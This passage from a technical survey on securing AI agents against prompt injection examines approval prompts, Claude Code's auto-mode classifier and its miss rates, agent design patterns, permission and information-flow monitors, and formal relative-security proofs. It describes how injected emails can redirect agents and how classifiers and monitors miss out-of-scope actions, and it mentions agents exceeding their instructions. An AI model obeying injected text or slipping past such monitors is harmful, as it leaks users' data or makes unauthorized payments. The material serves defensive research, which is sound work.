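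Fatigue explains only part of these errors. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made just 12 decisions each, and Anthropic's testers missed most dangerous commands even early in a session. In Yan's study, people who saw fewer prompts were no stricter. An email assistant should therefore ask for approval only before the few actions that would complete a breach, such as writing to a new recipient, and show where the contents came from. Approval then reduces successful attacks, but designers cannot assume that the user will notice one.

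### Letting a model approve

Claude Code's auto mode replaces most of these prompts with a model's judgement. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists it as the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it handles an action:

1. Tools that only read, and actions that match the user's narrow allow rules, go ahead without review. So do edits to files inside the project.
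2. A model called the classifier reviews everything else, including commands and web requests. It first gives a quick yes or no, leaning towards blocking.
3. If the first answer is to block, the classifier considers the action again with written reasoning.
4. If it still blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software asks the user.

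A separate detector scans the results of tools and adds a warning to the agent's context if they look like an injection.

The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' results. A hijacked agent therefore cannot use its explanations to persuade the classifier, and an attacker's web page never reaches the classifier directly. But this also prevents the classifier from determining whether a value in a tool call came from a legitimate record or from the attacker.

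Anthropic first reported that the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by its staff and missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude had exceeded its instructions. With so few cases, the true miss rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. Anthropic said at the time that auto mode was no substitute for careful human review of high-stakes systems.

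By August 2026 there was stronger evidence for auto mode. It blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study of paid testers, while the testers themselves blocked 13.6%. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then attacked auto mode with synthetic cases, and the improvements that followed cut its miss rate from 12% to 7%.

Anthropic also cites the commissioned test in which none of 720 injection attempts succeeded. But its latest models had an average attack success rate of only 0.09% in that test without auto mode, so the result is weak evidence of what the classifier adds. OpenAI's equivalent reviewer made a clearer difference. Attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time when it had full access and 5.83% of the time with the reviewer on.

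Independent researchers found much higher error rates when the user's request was vague. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cleaning up files without saying clearly which ones. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions that went too far, partly because 37% of all changes were edits inside the project, which the classifier never reviews. Among the actions it did review, it still missed 70% of those that went too far.

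In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) examined why reviewing models approve out-of-scope actions. They ran the same tasks on Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code. The agents' reviewers approved between 54% and 93% of out-of-scope actions, and using stronger reviewing models did not reliably help. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor the tools' output. For example, a user asked for old files to be deleted but didn't say to delete only their own.

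When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the permitted scope, the miss rates on the same actions fell to between 8% and 26%, and the reviewers blocked fewer legitimate actions. When the agents repeated the tasks with that sentence, they proposed no out-of-scope actions. This is a best case, because the added sentences came from the answer key. Still, stating the scope improved both security and usefulness, and the only extra work was writing down what the agent was allowed to do.

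| Test of Claude Code's auto mode | Harmful or unauthorised actions allowed | Legitimate actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Real actions by Anthropic's staff (Anthropic) | 17% | 0.4% |
| Synthetic data theft (Anthropic) | 5.7% | Not reported |
| Dangerous commands from the tester study (Anthropic) | 11% | Not reported |
| Ambiguous tasks (Ji and colleagues) | 81% | 32% of reviewed actions |
| Ambiguous tasks, actions judged again (Yang and colleagues) | 67% | 42% |
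| The same actions with the scope stated (Yang and colleagues) | 8% | 2% |

Whether auto mode counts as a "reliable means of validation" under Meta's rule depends on the attacker. If an injection gets past the agent's model with probability *p* and past the classifier with probability *m*, and the failures are independent, it gets past both with probability *pm*. With *p* at 1% and *m* at 7%, that would be 0.07%, or about one attempt in 1,400. But an attacker can look for text that defeats both, and *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* cites research in which attacks got past a model and its guard together.

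Willison accepts that auto mode is safer than asking people to approve every few steps. He still objects that 11% of dangerous commands got through, and he wants more independent confirmation. He also doubts that any classifier could stop an agent from installing a malicious package that its documentation presents as routine. Weeks after Anthropic published its results, Willison (2026) reported that Rehberger had found a way past auto mode.

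Both men advise running coding agents in a sandbox, with restricted network access and without the user's credentials. That suits a coding agent, which can often work on a copy of a project. An email assistant needs the user's real mailbox and has to write to real people, so its designers need limits that allow both.

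## Limiting what the agent can do after it reads untrusted text

Designers can let an email assistant both read and send mail, but restrict what it does after it reads something a stranger wrote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' guiding principle is that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be "impossible for that input to trigger any consequential actions". The principle also covers the agent's answers, because a reply can contain a link that leaks data or text that misleads the agent later. Unlike the Rule of Two, which counts an agent's abilities over a session, the principle allows a consequential action if the agent chose it before reading the untrusted input.

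### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build an agent on this principle. None of them produces a fully general-purpose agent.

The action-selector pattern is the strictest. The model turns the user's request into one of a fixed set of actions, and ordinary software carries it out. Nothing the action returns goes back to the model. A shop's chatbot built this way might only fetch a link to the customer's last order or point the customer to the right settings page. An injection in the order record has no effect because the model never reads the record. Text in the request can at most make the model choose the wrong action. The agent cannot do any task that its developer did not foresee or that requires reading what it found.

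Under plan-then-execute, the model writes a list of tool calls from the user's request alone, and the software runs that list regardless of what the results contain. An injection cannot add, remove or reorder calls, but it can change the values passed to a later one. The agent can't do tasks where the choice of next step depends on an earlier result. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) adds the useful restriction of providing only the tools needed for the current step. While the agent adds up a bill with a calculator, it has no email tool to misuse, even if the plan ends with sending an email.

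The map-reduce pattern sends each document to a separate model that has no tools and returns a short answer in a fixed format. A second stage combines the answers. If the user wants this month's invoices emailed to the accounting department, a separate model checks whether each file is an invoice, and the agent sends the files that are. An attacker can get a malicious file sent to accounting, which they could also have done with a real invoice, but the file cannot affect how the agent treats other files. This holds only if the model that writes the email does not read the files, since an injection would otherwise reach a model with tools. The pattern does not suit tasks that need several documents read together, such as finding contradictions between two contracts.

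The dual LLM pattern, which Willison proposed in 2023, is more general. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never reads untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable and gives the privileged model only the variable's name. To write to an address mentioned in a document, the privileged model calls the email tool with the variable's name as the recipient, and the software fills in the address just before sending. An injection never reaches the privileged model, but it can make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the email will go there. The agent also can't do tasks in which the privileged model must know what the text says to choose the next step.

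Code-then-execute replaces the list of calls with a program that can call both tools and quarantined models. An injection can change the data that the program handles but not the program itself. If the program contains a condition, the injection may also be able to affect which of the model's prewritten branches runs. In one of Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' case studies, an agent answers questions from company databases by generating code to analyse the data. No model reads the data, but the agent can no longer look at a result and decide that it needs another query.

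Context minimisation limits the influence of the user's own request, which the other patterns largely trust. Suppose a customer asks a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and adds text meant to secure a large discount. The model turns the request into a database query for current offers, and the software then deletes the request from the context. The model writes its reply from the query's results, so the customer's text can affect which offers the model looks up but not how it describes them. The reply also cannot reflect anything in the request that the query left out.

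### A file assistant in five designs

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues compare several of these patterns on an assistant that organises files on the user's computer. It might move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, sort downloads into categories, or identify songs and rename their files. The attacker controls some of the files and wants to run commands or steal data.

| Design | What the user gets | What a malicious file can do |
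|---|---|---|
| Full access to the command line | Every task in principle, with a risk of accidental deletions | Make the model run any command |
| The same, with the user confirming each command | The same tasks, with many prompts that non-experts cannot judge | Disguise a harmful command as a harmless one |
| Action-selector | Only the commands the developer wrote, with little search by meaning | Nothing, because the model reads no files |
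| Plan-then-execute | Tasks whose commands do not depend on earlier results | Misuse the planned commands |
| Isolated readers | Tasks that split into one question per file | Change the answer about itself |

Plan-then-execute protects the tax task less than it seems to. The task needs only two commands, one to find files and one to move them. If an injection can still set their arguments, an attacker can use the commands to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive. A stricter plan would also lock the destination folder to the one the user named in the request.

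Isolated readers avoid this problem because they cannot return free text. To collect tax documents, for example, a controlling model has a separate isolated model read each file, accepts only a yes or no to whether the file concerns tax, and moves the files that got a yes. To sort downloads, each reader picks from a fixed set of categories. The controller never sees the contents, and it should refer to files by number because the attacker may also have written the filenames. At worst, a malicious file is moved or copied to the wrong place.

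The song task fits this design less well because the new filename has to contain an artist and a title, which cannot be reduced to a yes-or-no answer or a choice from a short list of categories. The software would have to check the format of the name and keep the name away from the controller.

### A fixed plan for the email assistant

If a user asks the assistant to email today's schedule to their boss, the model plans two calls before it reads the calendar: one to read the calendar and one to email the boss. It leaves only the body of the email blank. A malicious invitation then cannot make the assistant search the mailbox, delete a message or write to a stranger, because the plan has no such step. But the body depends on the calendar, so the invitation can still add a request that the boss approve a payment.

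The harm a changed message body can do depends on which data and recipients the plan combines. In the schedule task, the only private data the agent has read is the schedule, which goes to the person the user chose. Replying to an outsider is riskier, because the plan must include a mailbox search based on the outsider's email and a reply to the outsider. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that a hidden injection could make the assistant search for extra sensitive information and encode it in the reply. The outsider would then receive that information through calls that were all in the plan.

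The recipients cannot always be named in a plan in advance. If the user wants to tell "regular collaborators" about a holiday, the assistant has to work out who they are from recent meetings or emails. An outsider who sends enough invitations might be included. Counting only meetings that the user accepted would make this harder, with little loss to the user.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues expect an email assistant with a fixed plan to remain nearly as useful, because untrusted data should rarely determine which actions it takes or in what order. *Trident* instead starts from the view that agents are most useful when they choose their next action based on what they read. For example, an agent can't plan its actions in advance if a user asks it to go through the inbox and handle whatever is there. *Trident* cites a count in which only 20 of the 97 tasks in the AgentDojo benchmark depend on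 data in this way. This supports using a fixed plan for ordinary office requests, although the benchmark's designers chose the tasks and users may ask more of better agents.

An agent can also write a new plan when the old one fails, which Del Rosario and colleagues describe as a way to recover from errors. But if the planner reads the failed step's result, it is exposed to prompt injection again.

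### Permissions written for each task

Software outside the model has to enforce these limits. The monitor can apply a list of permissions during a single task. For the schedule, the list would allow the agent to read today's calendar and send one email to the boss, and deny everything else. This works even if the agent has no fixed plan, because the monitor checks each call as the agent proposes it.

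Checking calls one at a time can miss harm that builds up, such as several payments that each stay under a cap but exceed it together. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that may buy one item and delegates the job to two others, each of which may also buy one. Both obey their limits, but the user gets two items. A timeout can also cause a duplicate purchase if the first one went through before the agent tried again. The agents therefore need a shared record in which one of them reserves the purchase before making it.

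The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent does it. Zhou and Zhang compare two ways of preparing a report. One processes approved records locally, while the other sends a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The second plan may need every permission it requests, even though the task itself does not. If *A*(*π*) is the set of permissions that plan *π* requires and *G* is the set the user has granted, the agent should look for an adequate plan with

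*A*(*π*) ⊆ *G*

before it asks for more.

Even a correct policy can fail if the service that carries out the action receives a credential broader than the policy. Suppose the user allows the agent to send one summary to Alice. If the system turns this permission into a general credential for sending mail, the mail service will also accept a message to Bob.

### Labels that follow the data

A list of permitted calls would allow the email to the boss no matter who wrote the body, because the list does not record where the values in a call came from. Labels add that information.

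Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, present FIDES, a Microsoft design that attaches two labels to each piece of data. An integrity label shows whether an attacker could have influenced it, and a confidentiality label shows who may read it. The labels stay with the data when the agent copies or combines it. Before each tool call, the monitor can apply two rules:

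- A consequential call may go ahead only if everything that shaped it is trusted.
- A call that sends information may go ahead only if every recipient is allowed to read that information.

When the agent combines two items, the result inherits the restrictions of both. If *R*<sub>1</sub> and *R*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of people who may read the two items, only people in *R*<sub>1</sub> ∩ *R*<sub>2</sub> may read the result. If *W*<sub>1</sub> and *W*<sub>2</sub> are the sets of people who could have written them, anyone in *W*<sub>1</sub> ∪ *W*<sub>2</sub> could have influenced the result.

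A language model's output may depend on anything in its context, so the output has to carry every restriction found there. If Ana's assistant reads three files and she then asks it to tell Ben that lunch has moved to one o'clock, the message has to carry the restrictions on all three files.

| File the assistant has just read | Who may read that file | Who may receive the assistant's next message |
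|---|---|---|
| None yet | | Anyone |
| Office budget | Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan | Ana, Ben, Cara, Dan |
| Hiring plan | Ana, Ben, Cara | Ana, Ben, Cara |
| Private note from Dan | Ana, Dan | Ana |

The monitor blocks the message to Ben, although nothing in it came from the files. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls this label explosion. Once every output carries every restriction, the labels no longer distinguish safe messages from unsafe ones. Integrity labels have the same problem, because one email from a stranger can stop the agent from taking any consequential action for the rest of the conversation.

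FIDES reduces the problem by combining labels with the dual LLM pattern. If a tool's result would add a restriction to the planner's context, the software puts it in a variable and shows the planner only the name. Otherwise, the planner sees the result. Suppose a user asks the agent to send their three latest emails to someone as a Slack message. The planner calls the email tool, receives a variable and passes it to the Slack tool. It never reads the emails, so the choice of tool and recipient remains trusted even though the message is not. The monitor can then require a trusted recipient but accept an untrusted message. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) likewise says the dual LLM pattern makes label checks more flexible.

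Another approach, which Costa and colleagues mention, is to identify the messages that influenced an output and run the model again with only those. The new output can carry a less restrictive label because the model had fewer messages in its context.

Labels cannot stop every leak. FIDES restricts direct flows of data, but an outsider may still learn something from the actions the agent chooses. *Trident* gives the example of an accepted meeting invitation, which tells whoever sent it that the user has nothing else planned then.

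### Controlled exceptions

Some legitimate tasks require an exception to the label rules. Declassification lets the agent release specified confidential information, such as one figure from a private budget. Endorsement lets it treat specified untrusted data as trusted for a particular purpose.

FIDES can make such exceptions for very short answers. A quarantined model answers a yes-or-no question about an untrusted email, and FIDES labels the answer as carrying at most one bit of information. The policy may then let the agent act on that answer, but not on a free-text answer from the same email.

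But the consequences of an answer depend little on its length. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent that asks whether a confidential draft is approved for release. A false yes sends the draft out of the organisation, whereas in the file assistant it puts one PDF in the wrong folder. The rule for an exception therefore has to specify who may answer the question as well as what form the answer may take.

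### Turning requests into policies

A monitor enforces only the policy it is given, but users state their wishes in ordinary language. If a user tells the assistant not to share anything sensitive, somebody has to define "sensitive" before software can check for it. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes that a correct policy should allow and forbid the same actions as the original request in every situation the agent can reach. Nobody can check this directly, because the request may be ambiguous and any automated judgement of its meaning is uncertain. Existing systems usually have a language model translate the request into a policy and do not validate the result.

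Formal checks can catch some mistakes in that translation. In *ActGov* (2026), a language model drafts rules using tool specifications, records of harmless tasks and records of attacks. The harmless tasks reveal rules that are too strict, and the attacks reveal missing ones. A solver then checks whether the new rules could ever violate a predefined security requirement. If it proves they cannot, and an administrator approves them, the rules go into use. The solver cannot prove that the security requirements capture what a user meant.

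How much the user has left undecided also matters. *Trident* compares three requests:

- "Send an email to Jane telling her I'll be 15 minutes late" names the whole action.
- A request to finish the pending tasks in Jane's email about a buffet fixes the sender and the subject, but not the tasks.
- "Do what Jane's email says" fixes only where to look.

*Trident* concludes that when a user asks an agent to do whatever an email says, no policy can always distinguish the user's intent from an attacker's. Better translation would not help, because the user has not said what they want. A little more detail would help, and Yang and colleagues' test suggests that adding it need not take much effort, since a sentence about scope sharply reduced errors.

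### Changing permissions during a task

Nobody can write all the permissions for the buffet request in advance, because the tasks are in the email. The policy has to change once the agent knows the tasks, but the email's author must not control how it changes.

Zhou and Zhang distinguish between filling in a detail of what the user has allowed and extending it. If the user lets the agent send a report to its contact at a partner company, the agent may get the contact's address from a trusted directory. If a document contains an instruction to copy another person as well, following it would require a new permission, which needs approval from someone with the authority to give it.

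*Trident* builds this distinction into an agent with three language models. The planner chooses actions but never reads untrusted text, while the data model reads that text but has no tools. The policy model writes the rules for a task before the agent reads any untrusted data, using the user's request, the tool definitions and a root policy that an administrator wrote for all tasks in that setting. A monitor made of ordinary software checks the output of all three models.

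When the user asks the agent to deal with the caterer's email that Jane forwarded, the permissions develop as follows:

1. The policy model sets a ceiling of one payment, plus replies to Jane and one supplier contact. At first, the agent may read and answer Jane's email but cannot pay anyone.
2. The policy model also selects a template from the root policy. The template permits one payment of up to $5,000 to an account from the company's vendor records.
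3. The data model reads the email and fills in a form. The planner learns whether there is an invoice and which of three approved vendors sent it. The amount and a draft reply remain hidden in variables.
4. The agent looks up the vendor. The monitor copies the account number from the vendor's record into the template, which makes the payment possible.
5. The agent pays the vendor, which uses up the permission.

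Because the account number comes from the vendor's record, an attacker's email cannot change it, but the email can still raise the amount to as much as $5,000. If the user mentions a limit of $2,500 in the request, the policy model can lower the cap to match.

*Trident* avoids label explosion in the planner by limiting how much information the planner receives from untrusted text. Every answer the planner receives uses up part of a fixed budget, measured in bits. A yes or no uses one bit, and a choice among three vendors uses log<sub>2</sub> 3, or about 1.58. A separate budget covers the information the planner can get from whether a call succeeded. These budgets limit how many different courses of action an attacker can cause, but a single bit can still select a harmful action if the policy permits it.

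If the planner proposes a call that the task's rules do not cover, the monitor does not ask the policy model for a new rule, because the attacker may have influenced the proposal. The monitor denies the call if it violates the root policy. If it doesn't, and all of its values are trusted, the monitor approves it without asking the user, so only the root policy limits a mistaken call. Otherwise, the monitor shows the exact call to the user, who can approve it once or request a rule for the rest of the task. Progent, by contrast, updates its permissions after a language model has read tool results, which gives an injection a way to widen them.

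*Trident* treats all three of its models as untrusted and relies on the monitor, the approval screen, the root policy, the user and the tools' own records, such as the sender's address from the mail server. The root policy takes the most work, because the researchers wrote theirs by hand and acknowledge that such policies may have gaps.

*ATrust* (Zhang and Lu, 2026) changes which text the agent may rely on, rather than changing a formal list of permissions. At the start of a task, only the user's request is trusted. After each tool call, a small language model splits the result into pieces and marks each as related or unrelated to the task, taking into account what it has already accepted. The software condenses the related pieces and adds them to the trusted text, which the agent uses to choose its next call.

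In one of Zhang and Lu's examples, a user with $1,810 in the bank wants to keep enough to pay an electricity bill and send Alice the rest. The electricity company's web page contains the billing form and an injected instruction to enter the user's bank details on a fake site. The detector PIGuard removes the whole page, so the agent guesses that the bill is $100 and sends $1,710, leaving too little for the actual bill of $156.90. ATrust removes the injection but keeps the form, so the agent finds the bill and sends the correct $1,653.10.

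ATrust relies on the small model to recognise what is relevant, even when an attacker is trying to mislead it. When Zhang and Lu added a false claim of trustworthiness to the injected text, the attack success rate rose from 3.6% to 12.1%. Relevant text can also be false. The attacker's account number in Fei and colleagues' landlord notice was directly relevant to paying the rent, so a relevance filter would probably keep it. *Trident* would treat that number as untrusted and either deny the payment or ask the user, depending on the root policy.

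ATrust is easier to set up for an agent that visits unfamiliar websites, where no administrator has a list of approved accounts or recipients. It can reduce the hostile text that reaches such an agent, but if the agent can make payments, a monitor still has to check where the money is going.

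## What can be proved under a stated threat model

Testing a monitor shows only that it stopped the attacks someone tried. A proof can cover every attack that the threat model allows, however many attempts the attacker makes, but it requires exact definitions of "secure" and of the attacker. Dongol defines both for plan-then-execute agents, which fix their plan before reading untrusted text.

### Why noninterference is too strict

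Noninterference, a definition from the early 1980s, requires that nothing an outsider observes depends on secret data. To check it, compare two runs in which the outsider sends the same messages but the user's private data differs. If the outsider can see any difference between the runs, the agent fails. Let *Act*(*r*) be what the attacker does in run *r*, and *Obs*(*r*) what the attacker observes. Then every two runs must satisfy

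*Act*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = *Act*(*r*<sub>2</sub>) ⟹ *Obs*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = *Obs*(*r*<sub>2</sub>).

In Dongol's meeting-reply example, Alice lets her assistant send her calendar to anyone who asks for a meeting. What an outsider sees depends on whether she is free on Tuesday, so the assistant fails even though it is doing what she wanted. Any agent that tells outsiders something about its user fails for the same reason. Declassification could permit the disclosure, but somebody would have to write a release policy for each task.

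An agent is not necessarily insecure when its model obeys an outsider. If an email instructs an assistant to send the calendar and the assistant obeys, the sender learns only what an ordinary meeting request would have revealed. But if the assistant also holds a password-reset code from another task, an injection that makes it send the code is a leak, because no meeting request would produce that code.

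### Comparing the agent with a reference

Relative security separates these two cases by comparing the agent with a reference agent. The reference agent follows the same plan under the same monitor, but its model never follows instructions in untrusted text. The model still reads that text as data, so it can recognise a meeting request. The agent is relatively secure if every leak it has also occurs in the reference agent.

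The idea comes from research on processors. To save time, a processor guesses which way a program will branch and starts work early. Even when the guess is wrong, the discarded work can leave traces that reveal secrets, as in the Spectre attacks. *Relative Security* (Dongol, Griffin and colleagues, 2024) defines a program as secure if this guessing adds no leaks to those of ordinary execution. The version for agents replaces guessing with obeying an injected instruction.

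A leak is a pair of runs in which the attacker does the same thing but observes different results. The actions have to match because otherwise they might explain the difference, and the attacker would learn nothing about the secrets. Let *Sec*(*r*) be the sequence of secrets that the agent reads in run *r*. The agent is relatively secure if, for every two of its runs with

*Act*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) = *Act*(*r*<sub>2</sub>) and *Obs*(*r*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *Obs*(*r*<sub>2</sub>),

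the reference has runs *v*<sub>1</sub> and *v*<sub>2</sub> with

*Sec*(*v*<sub>1</sub>) = *Sec*(*r*<sub>1</sub>), *Sec*(*v*<sub>2</sub>) = *Sec*(*r*<sub>2</sub>), *Act*(*v*<sub>1</sub>) = *Act*(*v*<sub>2</sub>) and *Obs*(*v*<sub>1</sub>) ≠ *Obs*(*v*<sub>2</sub>).

Each reference run must also start with the same memory as the agent run it matches.

The attacker may act differently in the reference runs than in the agent's runs, so the meeting assistant passes, at least for an injection that asks for the calendar. The reference ignores that injection, but it reveals the same calendars in response to a genuine meeting request. The agent that sends the reset code fails because no email makes the reference reveal the code.

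Allowing different actions also makes the definition too lenient in some cases. Suppose the reference is a plan that lets an outsider guess a four-digit code and answers only "right" or "wrong", and an injection makes the agent send the whole code. An outsider could tell any two codes apart through the reference by guessing one of them, so the agent counts as relatively secure. Yet the outsider now knows the code, whereas a wrong guess would have ruled out only one of 10,000 possibilities. Dongol defines a stricter version, uniform relative security, which this agent fails because the reference's input cannot depend on the secrets.

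Relative security limits what an injection can disclose beyond what the plan itself discloses. A designer can check the plan's own disclosures on the reference, where injection has no effect. If the reference reveals at most the calendar and the agent is relatively secure, the agent also reveals at most the calendar.

### Three axes of the threat model

Each of Dongol's results holds for a particular attacker, described along three axes.

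| Axis | Possibilities |
|---|---|
| What the attacker observes | The contents and order of messages; the timing of each step as well; refused requests or the agent's choice of pages as well |
| How the model obeys | One particular pattern of obeying; a class of patterns; every pattern |
| What an obeyed instruction can do | Make one tool call; run a whole program; corrupt an answer from the quarantined model in a dual LLM design |

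On the second axis, the attacker chooses which texts the model treats as instructions and at which steps it obeys them. A proof that covers every choice doesn't depend on how well a real model resists injection. Under this assumption, marking untrusted text gives no protection, because the attacker can make the model obey marked text.

Changing the threat model along one axis can change the result for the same agent. In one of Dongol's examples, an injection makes the agent request an internal tool that it may use only if a private setting is on. An outsider who sees only messages learns nothing about the setting. But if a refusal produces an error message that the outsider can see, the error reveals that the setting is off.

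The third axis matters when the plan has to send a reply after reading an email. The monitor can revoke the web tool but has to leave the send tool available. An injected program can then replace the reply's contents with a secret without calling any tool, and the plan sends the secret. Running the program in a sandbox that discards its changes prevents this attack.

### The fence theorem

A fence is a monitor rule that revokes certain tools when the agent first reads untrusted text. Dongol's fence theorem states that an agent with a fence is relatively secure for every plan and every text an attacker might write, under these conditions:

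- The agent has a plan fixed before it reads untrusted text.
- At the first untrusted read, the monitor revokes every tool that an injection can call.
- No trusted input gives those tools back.
- Each obeyed instruction makes a single tool call.
- The model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance, so it cannot decide when to obey by looking at a secret or at the monitor's answers.
- The attacker sees the contents and order of messages but not their timing.
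- The run ends, or, if it can continue forever, the model does not keep obeying forever.

The surrounding software must also meet these assumptions. Trusted software must run the plan. Every tool call must pass through the monitor, and untrusted text must pass through it before entering the context. The attacker must not see refusals, the monitor's state or the agent's internal steps. A new session must clear everything the model retains from untrusted text, and outsiders must not be able to write to the sources the plan trusts.

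The proof compares the agent with the reference step by step:

1. Before the first untrusted read, the context contains nothing from an attacker to obey, so both take the same steps.
2. At that read, the monitor revokes the same tools for both.
3. If the agent then makes an injected call, the monitor refuses it and the attacker sees nothing. The reference waits, and the agent's place in the plan does not change.
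4. When the agent takes a step of the plan, the reference takes the same step and gets the same answer from the monitor.

Every agent run therefore has a matching reference run with the same secrets, attacker actions and observations. This match is stronger than relative security requires, and it also implies the uniform version. The argument requires that, throughout the run, the monitor refuses every call an injection can make whenever the context contains untrusted text. Dongol proves the agent's side and the monitor's side of this condition separately, so one proof about the monitor works for every plan.

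The result supports the claim that narrowing the threat model can make an intractable problem solvable. An attacker who meets the conditions gains nothing from a thousand attempts, even if the model follows every instruction it reads.

An agent that handles one email after another needs the monitor to restore its tools between emails. If an old email is still in the context when that happens, the model can follow instructions in it. Restoring the tools only at the start of a new session prevents this, provided no untrusted text carries over from earlier sessions. The attack on ChatGPT's memory broke that condition, but Dongol shows that the guarantee holds again if loading the memory counts as an untrusted read and triggers the fence.

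### Where the fence has to go

The plan itself can also call a lock that revokes the send tool for the rest of the run. Dongol compares three positions for the lock.

| Fence | Order of steps | What an injection can send |
|---|---|---|
| Early | Lock, then read the email | Nothing |
| Middle | Read the email, lock, read a secret | Private data already in memory |
| Late | Read the email, read a secret, lock | The secret and anything else in memory |

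The middle fence can leak private data even though the agent reads the secret only after the lock. The agent may have started with private data from an earlier session, and an injection can make it send that data before the lock takes effect.

On a processor, a fence can go just before the code that would leak. In an example from Dongol and colleagues, the program loads a private value before the fence, which is safe because the load itself reveals nothing new. This doesn't work for agents because an injection adds its own leaking call, which the model can make at any point after reading the injection. The lock has to be in place before the first untrusted read to be sure of blocking that call.

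The order of actions also matters when the monitor limits how many the agent may take. Suppose it allows one message per run. If the agent sends the calendar before reading the attacker's email, the monitor will block any message an injection in the email tells it to send. If the agent reads the email first, the injection can make it send the reset code as its one message, and the monitor will then block the calendar reply.

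### Approving a tool or an exact message

A fence doesn't suit an agent that has to send a message after reading an email, but the user could approve each message. Approval in deployed products often fails because people don't notice the danger. Dongol gives two approval examples that assume the user makes no mistakes, and asks what the approval should cover.

In both examples, the agent repeatedly reads an email, gets Alice's approval for a reply and sends it. Its memory also contains private data that the plan never sends.

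With tool approval, Alice's decision permits the next message, whatever it contains. If the model follows an injection after she approves but before the planned reply goes out, it can send the private data to the attacker. Sending that message uses up the approval, so the monitor blocks Alice's reply. The reference would never have sent the data, so the agent isn't relatively secure.

With call approval, Alice permits only a message with the exact contents she approved. The injection still makes the agent try to send the private data, but the attempt succeeds only if that data happens to be the same as the reply she approved.

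| | Private data differs from the reply | Private data is the same as the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Injected message | The monitor refuses it | The monitor allows it |
| Planned message | The monitor allows it | The monitor refuses it, because the approval is used up |
| What the attacker receives | The approved reply | The approved reply |
| When it arrives | At the planned step | One step early |

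An attacker who sees only messages receives the same one whether or not the private data matches the approved reply. Call approval is secure against this attacker for every injection that asks the agent to send something, provided the model eventually stops obeying the injection. Every approved reply is then eventually sent, and nothing else is. An attacker who can also time the messages learns whether the private data matches the reply, so call approval is not secure against that attacker, even though the agent, monitor and injection are the same.

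The timing leak may be small, since a long random password will almost never match a reply. But if the private data is a yes or a no and Alice approves the reply "yes", the timing reveals which it is. An attacker may also be able to test other facts this way, because an injected call can compute its contents from anything in the agent's memory. Ordinary variation in a model's speed could hide a difference of one step. A designer could hide it more reliably by sending replies at fixed times, but this would delay some of them.

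The attacker who sees only messages is also weaker than a real recipient, because Dongol's definition compares two runs only if the same number of messages reaches the attacker between one read and the next. Suppose an injection makes the agent fetch a permitted page if a secret is 0 and a forbidden page otherwise. An attacker who can see the fetch learns whether the secret is 0, but the definition misses this leak because it never compares the two runs. The definition with timing catches it. The fence theorem avoids the problem because each agent run has a matching reference run that sends exactly the same messages.

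### What the proofs leave out

Dongol proved or refuted relative security for 25 example agents in about 31,600 lines of Isabelle/HOL, a language for proofs that a computer can check. Claude Code helped write the theorems and proofs, and Isabelle checked every proof. The conclusions therefore follow from the definitions, but it remains open how well those definitions describe a deployed agent.

The proofs do not cover an agent whose model chooses each call after reading the last result, as in the ordinary agent loop. Such an agent has no fixed plan, so there is no reference to compare it with. The proofs also exclude systems of several agents, mistakes by the planner, and side channels other than the timing of steps.

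Poisoned tools are also outside the stated scope, but Dongol analyses one case where a tool's description contains malicious instructions. If the agent treats the description as untrusted text and reads it first, the fence takes effect at the start of the session.

A monitor that denies every call counts as secure, because the reference runs under the same monitor and has all its calls denied too. Whether the agent can still complete its tasks must be checked separately. Restricting the summarising agent's web tool doesn't affect its work, but the email assistant still has to be able to send the schedule after reading the calendar.

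Dongol's analysis of the malicious tool description suggests a compromise for the schedule task. In that analysis, the mail server has a separate send tool for each recipient, and the fence leaves only the one for the recipient Alice chose. Similarly, when the email assistant reads the calendar, it could lose every tool except one that writes only to the boss. The theorem would then cover injections that call any of the revoked tools, but an outsider's words could still reach the boss.

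Removing a tool can also make a relatively secure agent insecure. Suppose the plan emails a secret to an outsider, and an injection sends the same secret through a web request. The agent is relatively secure because the reference leaks the secret too. If the monitor revokes only the email tool, the reference stops leaking the secret but the injection still leaks it, so the agent is no longer relatively secure. A proof of relative security therefore needs checking again after any change to the tools, whereas removing a tool never makes an agent less compliant with the Rule of Two.

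### Harmful actions that leak nothing

An injection can make an agent pay a stranger without revealing anything private, and relative security does not rule this out. A follow-up paper, *Relativising Integrity and Robustness* (Dongol, 2026), defines relative integrity to cover such actions. Relative integrity requires that any sequence of actions an attacker can cause through the agent is one an attacker could also cause through the reference, given the same trusted inputs.

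Suppose a user asks the agent to pay the invoice in Bob's latest email. An injection that adds a £1,000 payment to Mallory violates relative integrity, because no invoice would make the reference pay twice. An injection that makes the agent delete Bob's email afterwards also violates it. But an injection that changes the payee to Mallory does not, because the reference would also pay Mallory if the invoice named her. The designer has to fix that weakness in the plan, for example by restricting payments to the user's contacts.

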